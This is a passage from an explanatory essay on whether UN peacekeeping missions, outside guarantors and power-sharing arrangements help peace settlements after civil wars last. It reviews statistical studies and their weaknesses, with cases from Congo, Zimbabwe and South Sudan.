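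One remedy is to ask only whether missions help treaties last. Wars without treaties can then be left out, which reduces the need to extrapolate. That leaves the seven wars with missions and about 23 without, so few that one or two unusual cases could decide the result.

### Matching similar wars

Matching deals with the problem by discarding cases that have no close counterpart. Gilligan and Sergenti (2008), in *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?*, paired each post-war country that had a United Nations mission with the most similar country that had none, and compared how long peace lasted in the two groups. The same country without a mission could be paired with several that had one. The method estimates the effect of missions in the countries that received them, but not the effect they would have had elsewhere.

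Gilligan and Sergenti found that missions sent after civil wars helped peace last, but that missions sent during the fighting had no effect on when it ended. Their study covers the years after the Cold War and supports Fortna's conclusion for that period, using a method that relies less on the choice of formula.

There were few good matches. Leavitt and Miratrix use the same post-war data to teach matching in *A Matching Guide*. The data contain 19 cases with a United Nations mission and 68 without, and most cases in each group do not resemble any in the other. When Leavitt and Miratrix matched on all the available features, they found no acceptable partner for five of the 19 cases and left 36 of the 68 others unused. The remaining cases held about as much information as 17 matched pairs.

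Matching also accounts only for what researchers have measured. This version matches countries on the length and death toll of the last war, ethnic divisions, population, mountains, army size, income, democracy and region. It leaves out whether one side won and whether the parties signed a treaty. A country with a stalemate and a mission can therefore be matched to one with a victory and no mission, which would make missions look worse than they are. If instead the United Nations sent missions where it privately judged that the leaders were ready for peace, the comparison would make missions look better than they are.

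Walter's theory is about promises to protect the parties once they sign a settlement. Peacekeepers who arrive in the middle of a war may not have made such a promise, and may have come to deliver aid or protect civilians. The null result for missions sent during war is therefore better evidence that a mission cannot stop a war by its presence than that a promise of protection would not help.

### Using the Security Council's calendar

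A more ambitious approach uses an instrumental variable, which is something that changes where peacekeepers go but is unrelated to how a war is developing. Gilligan and Sergenti had rejected this method for United Nations peacekeeping because they thought its results would come mostly from the assumptions. Others have tried it using membership of the Security Council, which authorises missions. Eva Vivalt did so in a 2015 working paper, *Peacekeepers Help, Governments Hinder*. The best-documented attempt is *The Promise of Peacekeeping* (Carnegie and Mikulaschek 2020).

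African states take turns on the UN Security Council by region, and the Council's presidency passes to another member each month in alphabetical order. Neither schedule depends on how a particular war is going. Members want to calm conflicts near them, so they press for more peacekeepers in their own region while they have a seat.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how this can work. Gabon represented Central Africa on the Council in 1998 and 1999 and pressed it to support African peace efforts, and the Council approved the first observers for Congo within a month of a ceasefire accord. Tunisia then held the seat for two years and gave Congo less priority, and deployment stalled. Cameroon took over in 2002, Angola joined soon afterwards, and by July 2003 the Council had raised the mission's limit to 10,800 personnel. A new Congolese president and the withdrawal of foreign armies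 also made deployment easier in those years, so it's unclear from this case alone how much the seat mattered.

Carnegie and Mikulaschek therefore compared 2,894 months of civil war in 22 African countries from 1989 to 2014. When a country's region had a seat, the mission in that country was about 600 people larger. Dividing the change in civilian deaths associated with the seat by this change in mission size gives an estimate that every 100 additional peacekeepers prevented about five civilian deaths a month. Using the presidency instead of the seat gives about three.

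The method is valid only if a Council seat affects the war solely through the number of peacekeepers. A Council member might also arrange mediation, sanctions or aid. Carnegie and Mikulaschek checked several such channels and found no clear sign that a seat changed any of them.

The estimates are fragile in other ways. A statistic that measures how strongly the instrument affects mission size should be at least 10, by a common rule of thumb. It is 15 for the seats and 8 for the presidency, but falls to 6 and 3 with a different control for time. Congo also accounts for 42% of the civilian deaths in the data and had by far the largest average mission. Together, the published figures imply that a regional seat reduced deaths in an average war by about 30 a month, compared with an overall average of 45, but by only about 8 a month when Congo is excluded.

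The larger problem for the question of guarantees is that the study measures the number of civilians killed during a war. It excludes the United Nations mission in Mozambique because that mission arrived after the war there had ended. Seats also affected only the size of missions, with no detectable effect on whether the Council created a new one. So the study provides good evidence that more peacekeepers save lives during a war, but none about whether settlements last longer with a guarantor.

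Ratner reports in *Peacekeeping Work* that the reduction was confined to killings by rebels, with almost no effect on killings by governments, and suggests that missions hesitate to confront a government whose consent they need. The International Peace Institute (2025) found a similar pattern in more than 70 African conflicts from 1993 to 2023. United Nations missions were associated with less violence by armed groups, while missions run by others seemed better at limiting violence by the state. That analysis does not remove selection bias, and killing civilians in a war is different from attacking rebels who have disarmed. But in Walter's theory the government is usually the side that a guarantor has to deter, so it would be a serious weakness if United Nations missions could restrain only rebels.

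The newest work mostly studies particular places within countries. *In Search of Lost Peace* (Zeng 2025) combined maps of peacekeepers' bases with records of violence across Africa, and followed each area before and after the peacekeepers came. Conflict became less likely in those areas and stayed so, though deaths rose in the long run as the peacekeepers withdrew. Following the same area over time removes the effect of lasting differences between places, such as mountains or old ethnic divisions, but commanders may still have chosen areas where fighting was already about to decline. The study also measures the effect of nearby peacekeepers, whereas a guarantee is supposed to protect a whole settlement, including places without foreign soldiers.

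### Are guarantees a natural experiment?

In a natural experiment, circumstances outside the parties' control assign the treatment almost at random. For guarantees, this would require an event that led some settlements but not others to have a guarantor, for reasons unrelated to how likely the settlements were to last. The event would have to change the number or strength of guarantees substantially and affect peace only through them. Researchers would also need to follow every war the event affected, including those that never reached a settlement.

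Guarantees do not meet these conditions. In Walter's theory, a credible guarantor has a stake in the country, and that stake also affects peace in other ways, such as through trade, diplomatic pressure or control over a client's weapons. The parties also help decide whether there is a guarantee. In Zimbabwe they negotiated the promise of troops as one of the terms, so it was not assigned by something outside their control. A government that plans to break its word also has good reason to refuse a guarantor strong enough to stop it.

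Some recent decisions about peacekeeping depend less on the wars themselves. Campbell and Cunningham attribute the lack of new United Nations missions to divisions among the Security Council's permanent members, and expect the loss of American funding to make future missions less likely. Peacekeeping personnel fell by nearly half between 2016 and 2025. An unrelated quarrel between great powers or an American budget cut could leave one settlement without peacekeepers when a similar one a few years earlier had received them. That would be closer to random assignment than anything in the older data. But host governments are also withdrawing their consent more often, very likely for reasons connected with their own plans. There are also few new settlements to study, and comparing them would again show the effect of missions, not guarantees.

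Even if guarantors were assigned by lottery, comparing countries that got one with countries that didn't would measure the combined effect of the guarantee and everything else guarantors bring, which often includes money and monitoring. A government might keep its promises for the aid alone. According to *The Role of Foreign Aid in Procuring and Sustaining*, which covers up to 163 conflicts between 1947 and 2011, the prospect of future aid helps persuade governments to accept peacekeepers, so missions and money tend to go to the same countries. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl (2005), in *Evaluating Multilateral Interventions in Civil Wars*, note that many people also credit United Nations missions with legitimacy, impartiality and technical skill.

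The prospect of a guarantee also affects which enemies sign settlements. Suppose no guarantor is available in 100 wars, and only the 30 pairs of enemies who trust each other most sign a settlement. Six of these settlements (20%) fail and 24 last. In another 100 similar wars, a guarantor is available. The 30 most trusting pairs sign, and only three of their settlements fail. Another 40 pairs, who would have fought on without a guarantor, also sign, and 12 of these riskier settlements fail.

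In the second group, 15 of the 70 settlements fail, or 21%. The number of wars that end in lasting peace rises from 24 to 55. A researcher whose study starts when the fighting stops would compare only settlements, miss nearly all of this benefit, and conclude that guarantees made no difference.

Outsiders might instead make settlements less likely. *Effectiveness of Peacekeeping Operations* (Di Salvatore and Ruggeri, 2017) describes a 2005 study by Michael Greig and Paul Diehl, who found fewer negotiations where peacekeepers were present, and less success when talks did take place. Peacekeepers may make a stalemate bearable, so the parties feel less pressure to compromise. Or peacekeepers may go to the disputes that are hardest to settle, which is the same selection problem. Neither study of missions sent during war tested what would happen if an outsider promised in advance to enforce whatever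 the parties signed.

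## Is it the threat of force that keeps the peace?

A guarantee is a threat to punish violations, but guarantors usually also provide things that might keep the peace on their own, such as soldiers to stand between two armies, observers, aid and practical help. Studies disagree about which of these matters most. Peace has lasted longer where the United Nations deployed more troops. It has also lasted longer where the UN made benefits conditional on compliance, whether or not the mission had authority to use force. Neither finding isolates the effect of threatening force, because the number of soldiers in a country is a poor measure of how likely an outsider is to fight.

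### The parts of a guarantee

In the earlier invented example, the government gets 55 by keeping the deal, 90 by betraying rebels who have disarmed, and 40 from war. Each part of a guarantee changes these calculations differently.

Deterrence lowers the value of betrayal, and in the example it works if the expected punishment is at least 35. If deterrence keeps the peace, a side that wants to attack should hold back while it believes the outsider would fight, and attack once it stops believing this, even if the number of soldiers hasn't changed. Leaders' private papers or later interviews should also show that they weighed the outsider's response.

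How often peacekeepers use force is a poor guide to whether the threat of force keeps the peace, since they don't have to carry out a threat that works. Uppsala University's *The Peacekeeping Activity (PACT) Dataset 2.0* distinguishes eight ways in which peacekeepers carry out their activities, of which assisting others is the most frequent and providing security the least. One would expect this pattern if force hardly mattered, but also if the threat of it worked well.

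Physical separation makes an attack less likely to succeed. Suppose a successful attack gives the government 90, a failed one leads back to war, worth 40, and s is the chance of success. The government will keep the deal if

90s + 40(1 − s) ≤ 55, or s ≤ 0.3

Troops who guard the rebels' camps and patrol a buffer zone can therefore protect the rebels without threatening to punish anyone, provided they cut the chance of a successful attack to 30%. They may also stop a stray patrol or a rogue unit from restarting a war that neither leadership wants. If separating the armies is what keeps the peace, clashes should become rarer where the troops are and stay about as frequent elsewhere. A buffer zone is less useful once the two armies have to merge.

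Verification changes what the parties believe. The rebels in the example refuse to disarm if they put the chance of betrayal at 40%, but they will disarm if observers' reports lower their estimate to 30%. Evidence of this effect would be parties accepting the observers' findings and dropping their accusations or correcting their conduct. In El Salvador, after the 1992 settlement, the governing party passed a law that would have kept two security forces, the National Guard and the Treasury Police, in existence for longer. The United Nations mission agreed with the rebels that this broke the terms, and Maekawa and colleagues credit the mission with keeping demobilisation on course.

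Outsiders can enforce a settlement without soldiers by withholding aid and recognition from a side that breaks its word. They must still have benefits left to deliver when a side is tempted to break the agreement, because a government can't lose money it has already spent. Outsiders can also set conditions for rebels, such as requiring them to disarm before they can become a legal party. To test whether this approach works, researchers can check whether outsiders suspend benefits after a violation and whether the offender then complies. Donors may be reluctant to cut off aid to a poor country because doing so also hurts people who broke no promise.

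Bougainville's 2001 settlement with Papua New Guinea promised constitutional changes that would take effect only after a small United Nations observer mission had verified that the weapons were in double-locked containers under its supervision.

Practical help makes the terms easier to carry out. Outsiders can train police, register voters, draft laws or pay for reforms that a bankrupt government could not afford. This help matters most when leaders want to comply but can't. If it works, the parties should comply better even with terms that have little to do with military security, and missions without soldiers should have some effect.

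### More troops, longer peace

The strongest statistical evidence that armed force helps keep the peace comes from Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2016). They followed peace between governments and individual rebel groups after African civil conflicts from 1989 to 2010, and recorded how many United Nations troops, police and unarmed observers were in each country each month. Their survival model controlled for the country's wealth, population and political system, the length and death toll of the conflict, how it had ended, and killings of civilians since then. The risk of renewed fighting fell as the number of troops rose, but more police or observers had no such effect.

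Among conflicts that ended in a settlement or died down without one, 3,000 troops were associated with a risk of renewed conflict about 85% lower than with no troops, a hazard ratio of about 0.15. If 59% of settlements would survive five years without troops, 92% would survive with 3,000. The formula also implies that another 3,000 troops would cut the remaining risk by 85% again, leaving it 98% lower than with none, which is hard to believe. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because the result held when Hultman and colleagues used the logarithm of troop numbers, which allows for diminishing returns.

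In one statistical study, peace lasted longer when the mandate let peacekeepers use "any means necessary", and the number of troops still made a difference after allowing for the mandate. Both results fit the idea that the threat of force keeps the peace. But peacekeepers from regional organisations made no clear difference, although West African forces had shown in Liberia and Sierra Leone that they would fight rebels. The model included only whether a regional force was present, so it can't show whether forces more willing to fight did better.

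Hultman and colleagues use the commitment problem to explain the troop result. They argue that a large deployment shows the United Nations is willing to commit resources and makes withdrawal politically difficult. But they also note that more troops can patrol more territory, widen the buffer zone and disarm more fighters. Any of these activities could reduce the risk of renewed war, even if neither side expected the peacekeepers to punish a violation.

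The timing of deployments also makes the effect of troops hard to measure. The United Nations had withdrawn most of its 7,000 troops from Angola before full-scale war resumed there in 1998. In monthly data, a case like this counts as peace surviving under a large force and failing under a small one. That is correct if the withdrawal made war possible, but it exaggerates how much the troops protected the peace if they left because it was already failing.

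The evidence on observers is weaker than the evidence on troops. Troop numbers can differ by thousands between missions, but observers usually number in the hundreds at most, so their effect is harder to detect. Other studies disagree about soldiers and police. In Caplan and Hoeffler's worldwide data, more soldiers were associated with a higher risk of renewed war and more police with a lower one. Campbell and Di Salvatore (2023), in *Keeping or Building Peace?*, agree with Hultman and colleagues, finding that a sizeable troop presence is associated with less violence and longer peace.

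### Incentives instead of force

Matanock and Lichtenheld (2022), in *How Does International Intervention Work to Secure Peace Settlements After Civil Conflicts?*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. They collected new data on whether UN-led missions from 1989 to 2012 used conditional incentives, meaning political, economic or legal benefits that depended on compliance with the peace process. They compared these incentives with authorisation to use military coercion, which they describe as "neither commonly used nor necessary to ensure peace". Conditional incentives were consistently associated with a lower risk of renewed conflict, whether or not the mission was also authorised to use force.

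That pattern held after Matanock and Lichtenheld controlled for observed differences in where missions went. But the selection problem remains, because outsiders may find it easiest to attach conditions where the parties badly want what is offered, and such parties may be more likely to keep the peace anyway.

The finding is evidence against the view that settlements need soldiers who may fight, but not against enforcement in general, because withholding a promised benefit also punishes violations. For the government in the example, losing aid worth 35 has the same effect as a 50% chance of losing 70 to military punishment.

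Two books on how missions work inside particular countries also give non-military pressure a large role. Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) describes four ways peacekeepers can prevent a new war: changing what war and peace are worth to each side, reducing uncertainty about the other side's intentions, keeping accidents and rogue groups from causing escalation, and stopping one side from shutting the other out of politics. Fortna interviewed former enemies in Mozambique, Sierra Leone and Bangladesh, and gave political and economic leverage more weight than military deterrence. Fortna also found traditional missions to be the most successful type, whereas Doyle and Sambanis had found the strongest evidence for multidimensional ones.

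Lise Morjé Howard's *Power in Peacekeeping* (2019) distinguishes verbal persuasion, financial inducement and coercion. The main examples are Namibia for persuasion, southern Lebanon for inducement and the Central African Republic for coercion. In Howard's account, even coercion usually stops short of offensive force, because peacekeepers seldom have the means to defeat an army.

Case studies can follow a decision step by step, which a regression can't do. But former leaders may not want to admit in interviews that they were afraid of foreign soldiers, and may prefer to credit their own statesmanship or the aid their followers received. Interviews could therefore understate the effect of deterrence.

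### Getting the terms carried out

Some researchers measure how much of an agreement the parties carried out, rather than whether war resumed. Maekawa and colleagues scored the implementation of 30 comprehensive agreements year by year, leaving out provisions about the United Nations itself. In their model, an agreement with no UN personnel in the country scored 69.6% on average, and one with more personnel than three-quarters of the sample scored 71.0%.

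This difference is small, but it covers only a single year. Because each year's score depends heavily on the previous one, about 81% of any gain in the model carries into the next year. If the same mission stayed for five years, its contribution would grow to nearly five percentage points. Political missions, which provide services such as mediation and constitutional advice without needing troops, had no clear effect of their own.

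Studies disagree even on whether peacekeepers help or hinder the implementation of agreements. Madhav Joshi, SungYong Lee and Roger Mac Ginty found in 2017 that agreements with peacekeepers were carried out less fully. One explanation they offered is that missions concentrate on security and lack the political mandate to make verification work. Maekawa and colleagues found a positive effect after accounting for the size of missions and the difficulties they expected each agreement to face. Harder agreements probably attract more peacekeepers, which could make missions look harmful in one model and only slightly helpful in another.

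A mission is also rarely responsible for the whole agreement. Mailhot (2025), in *How UN Peacekeeping Missions Enforce Peace Agreements*, compared the terms of agreements with the mandates of all United Nations missions from 1989 to 2015 and found that mandates often covered only a minority of the provisions. Three features of a mandate had distinct effects on implementation and on renewed conflict: the share of provisions the mission was to enforce, the kinds of provisions, and how deeply the mission was to be involved in carrying them out. These effects varied over time.

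Mailhot's results are a good reason not to treat enforcement as a single quantity. A mission might protect fighters well while they disarm but have no mandate to act when the government later blocks a land reform. However, Mailhot's "enforcement" covers a mission's involvement in carrying out the terms, which is broader than a promise to punish violations, so a mission could score highly by doing a lot of work without threatening anyone.

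Campbell and Di Salvatore argue that fear of attack is only one of two commitment problems. Even when nobody expects an attack, the politicians in a power-sharing government may refuse to carry out reforms that would deprive them of office or money, and the state may be too poor to pay for them. Because soldiers do little about either obstacle, Campbell and Di Salvatore examined whether missions did better when their mandates prioritized peacebuilding tasks, such as political dialogue, elections and reform of the courts and security forces.

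The data cover 60 missions in 31 countries from 1996 to 2017. A year counted as a success if the country had gone two years without active conflict and political inclusion had improved since the year before. Among cases matched on political exclusion, armed violence and initial troop numbers, missions that were mainly about peacebuilding raised the chance of success by about 20 percentage points. The chance rose from roughly 4% when peacebuilding tasks made up 60% of the mandate to 30% when they made up 75%.

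But when Campbell and Di Salvatore tested the two halves of this measure separately, peacebuilding mandates alone had no effect on peace or inclusion. Troops were associated with longer peace but not with greater inclusion. So the study gives little reason to think peacebuilding tasks can replace troops in preventing a new war, though they may help make peace more inclusive when combined with troops.

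Campbell and Di Salvatore describe a political mission in Burundi with about a dozen civilian staff and no peacekeepers. It helped bring the parties to the 2000 Arusha agreement and kept them talking afterwards. In April 2003, the Tutsi leader of the transitional government handed power to a Hutu successor. South African soldiers had by then been protecting returning politicians for well over a year, so the handover doesn't show that mediation alone would have been enough.

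*UN Peacekeeping and the Rule of Law* (Blair 2020) also found that different personnel do different things well. In African countries at peace, UN missions were associated with a stronger rule of law. The association was stronger for civilian staff than for uniformed personnel, and appeared only where the mission involved the host state in reform.

### Why the findings conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from what each study measures.

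| Source | What it measures about a mission | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Hultman and colleagues | Number of troops, police and observers | A longer time before fighting resumes |
| Matanock and Lichtenheld | Conditional incentives and authority to use force | No renewed conflict |
| Maekawa and colleagues | Total personnel, and whether there is a political mission | More of the agreement carried out |
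| Mailhot | Share and type of provisions to enforce, and depth of involvement | More of the agreement carried out, and no renewed conflict |
| Campbell and Di Salvatore | Share of the mandate devoted to peacebuilding | Two years without conflict and rising political inclusion |

A settlement can succeed on one of these outcomes and fail on another. If a government keeps its former enemies out of politics but faces no fighting, the settlement is a success by Hultman and colleagues' measure but a failure by Campbell and Di Salvatore's. Two sides might also carry out most of an agreement and go back to war over the rest.

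Troop numbers and legal authority are also poor measures of a threat. A small, lightly armed force can act as a tripwire if an attack on it would bring in a stronger power. Suppose the government in the example faces 500 peacekeepers from a country that has a 0.6 probability of sending its army if they are attacked. The government's expected loss from betraying the rebels is 42, so it keeps the deal. If it instead faces 5,000 peacekeepers whose governments have only a 0.2 probability of intervening, its expected loss is 14 and it attacks, unless the troops physically stop it. A researcher who counted soldiers would rate the larger force as the stronger guarantee, and one who read the mandates might find that neither force was authorized to use coercion.

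A mission without authority to use force could still keep the peace through military deterrence if it acts as a tripwire. Matanock and Lichtenheld's finding would then be correct about mandates but less informative about threats of force. Tripwires can't fully explain the finding on their own, because the missions with conditional incentives would also have to be the ones with strong backing.

Strong backing and incentives may well go together, since governments that care about a country tend to send both soldiers and money. In Sierra Leone, one of the cases Hultman and colleagues use to illustrate the value of troops, the United Nations greatly enlarged its force in 2000 and 2001, and the war then ended. But Britain had also sent troops in May 2000. The number of United Nations soldiers rose along with outside interest in the country, so it's hard to say how much the additional peacekeepers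 achieved on their own.

If large missions offer conditional incentives more often than small ones, they can appear to prevent war even when their troops have no effect. Suppose incentives reduce the chance of renewed war from 50% to 20%, and troops make no difference. If 80 of 100 large missions offer incentives, war resumes in 26 cases (16 with incentives and 10 without). If only 20 of 100 small missions offer them, war resumes in 44 (4 with incentives and 40 without). Large missions would appear to cut the risk by about two-fifths. If troops worked and incentives did not, the same overlap would make incentives look effective.

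Researchers could separate the effect of a mission's size from that of its incentives by comparing large missions that offered no incentives with small ones that did. But there are few missions of either kind, and each may be unusual in other ways. The two factors may also depend on each other, since a threat to cut off aid has little effect if the government can seize the whole country before donors react.

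### How far enforcement can be isolated

The evidence supports outside leverage in general more strongly than military force in particular. Adding observers made no clear difference in Africa, and political missions alone did not improve implementation, so observing and advising may often not be enough. Bougainville is among the exceptions, and the mission in Colombia has only verified compliance. Studies that find benefits from troops can't separate the effect of fear of punishment from that of the troops' other work, and those that find benefits from incentives can't rule out the influence of a background military threat.

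To isolate the effect of the threat, researchers would need to compare settlements with similar numbers of soldiers, observers and aid workers but different chances that an outsider would fight. They could record which states had promised reinforcements, whether those states had forces nearby, and how they had responded to earlier attacks on peacekeepers. None of the mission studies described here measures what the parties expected the outsiders to do.

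Missions too weak to protect anyone by themselves are especially useful for testing whether the threat of force keeps the peace, because keeping the two sides apart can't explain their success. The Commonwealth force in Zimbabwe was one such mission. Mugabe's testimony about it is more direct evidence of deterrence than the statistical studies, but it comes from one leader in one war, and that settlement had other safeguards too.

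## Does sharing power make settlements last?

Besides relying on an outside guarantor, the parties to a settlement can share power, so a side that has given up most of its weapons keeps some protection of its own. Early studies found that settlements lasted longer the more kinds of power they shared. Later work on larger data sets doesn't support judging settlements by the number of kinds alone, and suggests that power-sharing helps most when the parties carry it out and when it outlasts the first election. Some forms can replace part of an outside guarantee, but others are only promises that may themselves need a guarantor.

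### Four kinds of power-sharing

The political scientist Arend Lijphart argued from the 1960s onwards that a deeply divided country can stay democratic if every community is sure of a place in government. His examples were peaceful countries such as Belgium and the Netherlands. *Managing Conflict after Civil War* (Hoddie 2014) describes how later researchers adapted the idea to countries emerging from war and distinguished four kinds of power-sharing.

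| Kind | What the parties share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Posts in the cabinet, parliament or civil service | Bosnia's presidency has three members, one from each main community |
| Military | Places in a joint army or its command, or the right to keep separate forces | Bosnia's Serbs kept their own army after the 1995 settlement |
| Territorial | Self-government for a region | The Philippines promised Muslims on Mindanao an autonomous region in 2014 |
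| Economic | Revenue, land, natural resources or aid | The same agreement gave the region a share of its resource revenue |

Supporters of power sharing believe it keeps the peace in several ways. The most direct is that a group with its own soldiers or territory can still defend itself, so the government gains less by betraying it.

Political posts can give a group a veto over decisions that would harm it. Burundi's constitution gives the Tutsi minority a larger share of seats than its share of the population and requires a two-thirds majority for major laws. A veto works only while the government follows its own rules, so it offers little protection against a coup or a massacre.

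Power-sharing also lowers the stakes of elections. In the earlier invented example, the deal is worth 45 to the rebels and war is worth 30. If losing the first election would leave them with only 15, they will go back to war while they still can if they think their chance of losing is above 50%. If the constitution assures the losers of posts and revenue worth 35, the rebels do better in the settlement than at war, however likely they are to lose.

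Finally, sharing power may be a costly signal, meaning an action that requires a sacrifice a leader who planned to cheat would not make. A president who hands ministries to former rebels gives up real power and risks a revolt by hardliners. But signing a promise to share power requires much less sacrifice than carrying it out, so a dishonest leader can sign too.

### Are more kinds better?

Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, examined 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They counted how many of the four kinds of power sharing each settlement included, and found that peace was more likely to last when a settlement included more of them. They developed the argument further in their 2007 book, *Crafting Peace*.

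Hoddie offers three reasons why several kinds of power sharing might work better than one. They can reinforce each other, as when a region's revenue helps a minority party to compete in elections. They also serve as insurance, because a group that never gets its promised places in the army may still have its seats in the cabinet. And a leader who makes several kinds of concession gives up more, which makes the leader's commitment to peace more credible.

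Hartzell and Hoddie's 2001 study with Donald Rothchild linked both guarantees and territorial autonomy to more durable settlements. The estimated effect of autonomy was very large, with a hazard ratio of 0.04. If 59% of settlements without autonomy survived five years, that ratio would imply that 98% of those with it did. An estimate this extreme usually means that very few settlements with the feature failed, so one or two more failures could make the effect look far smaller.

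Newer data give less support to the idea that peace lasts longer when a settlement includes more kinds of power-sharing. Fontana, Kartsonaki and colleagues (2020) compiled 286 agreements from 1989 to 2016 in *The dataset of Political Agreements in Internal Conflicts (PAIC)* and used them to repeat the main test in *Crafting Peace*. Each additional kind of power-sharing was associated with a 17% lower risk of renewed conflict over the five years after an agreement (a hazard ratio of 0.83). If that estimate were exactly right, four kinds together would roughly halve the risk. But the standard error implies a 95% range for the hazard ratio of 0.59 to 1.19, so the data are also compatible with no effect or a modest increase in risk.

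Fontana and colleagues left out territorial self-government, the kind of power sharing that had looked most effective in 2001, because they regard it as dividing power rather than sharing it. They added shares of the courts, the civil service and commissions. Their data also average nearly five agreements per country, whereas Hartzell and Hoddie counted settlements of whole wars.

When Fontana and colleagues tested each of the six kinds of power-sharing separately, only power-sharing in commissions and similar bodies clearly reduced the risk, with a hazard ratio of 0.36 (implied range 0.15 to 0.88). Joint commissions could plausibly help by giving the parties somewhere to take disputes. In Mozambique, the government and RENAMO used such commissions to agree on how many soldiers the government had. But even if none of the six kinds had any effect, at least one would appear significant about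 a quarter of the time, so this finding needs testing on other data.

In *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace* (2016), Gates, Graham and colleagues studied power-sharing in countries worldwide, both with and without a recent war. They found that only institutions that constrain the government, such as guaranteed civil liberties and independent courts, made civil war less likely. These institutions protect ordinary people from repression, while cabinet posts mainly protect leaders. This suggests that dividing up ministries may not be enough, though a country just out of war may have no courts able to restrain its army.

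### Promises and practice

Rebels may never receive the share of the army that a settlement promises them. Hoddie and Hartzell (2003), in *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, studied the 16 agreements from 1980 to 1996 that shared or divided military power. The parties fully carried out these terms in only half of the cases, and peace was significantly more likely to last where they did. Hoddie and Hartzell interpret full implementation as a costly signal that both sides are serious about peace.

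That interpretation may be right, but the same pattern would appear even if implementation had no effect, because a settlement that collapses early never has time to merge its armies. Suppose that merging armies takes two years and that four of 16 settlements collapse before then. Of the 12 still standing, eight complete the merger and four don't, and a quarter of each group later fails. Peace then fails in two of the eight cases with full implementation (25%) and in five of the eight without it (63%), although merging the armies made no difference. Rwanda's 1993 settlement, for example, never produced a joint army because extremists destroyed the settlement first.

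In a 2008 study of 83 peace agreements signed between 1989 and 2004, Anna Jarstad and Desirée Nilsson examined whether the parties carried out power-sharing terms as well as whether they agreed to them. Peace lasted longer where the parties had carried out military or territorial power-sharing, but carrying out political power-sharing made no clear difference. They argue that giving up territory or control of soldiers shows real commitment because it is a large sacrifice, while taking seats in a joint cabinet requires little sacrifice.

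In 2009 Karl DeRouen, Jenna Lea and Peter Wallensteen likewise found that agreements with military and territorial provisions lasted longer. But they gave almost the opposite explanation, that governments keep these promises because doing so requires them to give up less than sharing control of the state would. The two teams explain the same result with conflicting claims about how much governments give up, so the result is poor evidence for either explanation. It fits at least as well with the simpler idea that soldiers and territory help a group defend itself.

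In a 2009 article, Michaela Mattes and Burcu Savun distinguished terms that reduce the parties' fear of each other, such as power-sharing, from terms that make returning to war harder, such as separating the armies. Settlements with more terms of either kind were less likely to break down, and political power-sharing seemed to help. This conflicts with Jarstad and Nilsson's result, perhaps partly because "political power-sharing" covers very different arrangements.

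### Shares that end with the first election

In *Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection*, Johnson distinguishes temporary from lasting political power-sharing. A transitional coalition gives rebels cabinet posts until the first election. A constitutional arrangement, such as reserved seats or a minority veto, stays in force no matter who wins.

In Johnson's theory, the government has an advantage over the rebels because it never fully disarms and usually controls the money, police and officials that help to win elections. Rebels who expect to lose the vote know they will then have neither posts nor an army, so they may go back to war before it takes place. Johnson calls this pre-emptive defection. It differs from Walter's account in that the government may have kept its word up to then.

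To test this, Johnson collected 124 settlements signed between 1975 and 2015, which involved 168 pairs of a government and a rebel group. A settlement counted as a success for a pair if their fighting stopped within six months and did not resume for at least five years. That happened for 72 pairs, or 43%. The table gives the predicted chance of success for an otherwise average conflict.

| Feature compared | Terms of the settlement | Chance of success |
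|---|---|---|
| Political posts | No power-sharing | 58% |
| | Transitional coalition | 22% |
| | Lasting constitutional share | 94% |
| Centre and regions | Lasting share of central government or military command | 53% |
| | Powers or revenue for regions | 67% |
| | Both | 92% |
| Army | Rebel troops join the army | 29% |
| | Troops join and rebel leaders share command | 82% |

The percentages for each feature come from a separate model, so they can be compared only within a group. In the model that gives 53% for a lasting share of power at the centre, for example, settlements with neither lasting arrangement would succeed about one time in four at most, so the 53% does not mean that such a share is worse than no power-sharing. The rate for settlements with neither arrangement is low partly because they include the ones with transitional coalitions.

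Earlier studies disagreed partly because most of them combined temporary and lasting shares of power. When Johnson combined all forms of power-sharing into one measure, it had no statistically significant effect. The army results also make sense, because rebels who send their soldiers into a national army lose their main bargaining tool unless their leaders have some say over how that army is used.

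The size of the effects is less certain. Only about 22 of the 124 settlements had a lasting political share, and some of the codings are debatable. In Johnson's list of 16 African settlements, all eight with constitutional power-sharing succeeded and all eight with transitional power-sharing failed. The constitutional cases include Angola's 2002 agreement, which UNITA signed after the government had killed its leader and nearly defeated it. They also include Liberia's 2003 accord, best known for a transitional government that lasted until an elected one took over in 2006. Governments may also be more willing to write permanent concessions into a constitution when they already intend to honor them. Johnson found that no measured feature of a conflict clearly predicted which terms the parties would choose, but their intentions could still have differed.

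### Merging armies in eastern Congo

The Democratic Republic of Congo's 2003 settlement gave the country one president and four vice-presidents, two of them from rebel movements. All these posts were due to end after the 2006 elections. The Congolese Rally for Democracy (RCD), a Rwandan-backed rebel movement, won less than 5% of the vote. Johnson cites the writer Jason Stearns, who argues that RCD leaders had expected to lose and supported a new rebellion in the east to keep their influence there.

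Laurent Nkunda, a former RCD officer, had refused to take up a post in the new national army and went on to lead the CNDP rebellion. In March 2009 the government agreed to absorb the CNDP's fighters into the army. It did so within weeks, but many stayed together under their old officers in the eastern provinces of North and South Kivu. When the government tried to break up this network in 2012, several hundred soldiers mutinied and formed M23, a group named after the date of the 2009 agreement, 23 March. M23 captured Goma, the region's largest city, that November.

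This history supports Johnson's distinction between integrating soldiers and sharing command, but it also shows that sharing command can help former rebels return to war. The former rebels had commanders in the army, who used their power to keep their own forces under separate control. Those forces protected the former rebels from the government, but also made it easy to start another war. M23 said that the government had broken the 2009 agreement. Its leaders also had land and mining interests to defend, and United Nations investigators concluded that Rwanda was supporting them, which Rwanda denied.

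The Congolese army and a United Nations brigade with orders to attack defeated M23 in 2013, but the rebels returned to war in late 2021. They captured Goma again in January 2025 and Bukavu, the other main city of the Kivus, in February. The government and M23 signed a framework for peace in Doha that November, leaving most of the details for later. Within a month M23 also took the city of Uvira, but it later withdrew. After three attempts to absorb rebels into the army, the government has good reason to fear taking in M23's units intact, and M23 to fear breaking them up.

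### South Sudan's two agreements

Civil war broke out in South Sudan in December 2013 after President Salva Kiir split with Riek Machar, the vice-president he had dismissed. Their 2015 agreement restored Machar to office and divided the cabinet by fixed percentages. Machar returned to Juba, the capital, in April 2016 with more than 1,000 of his own soldiers.

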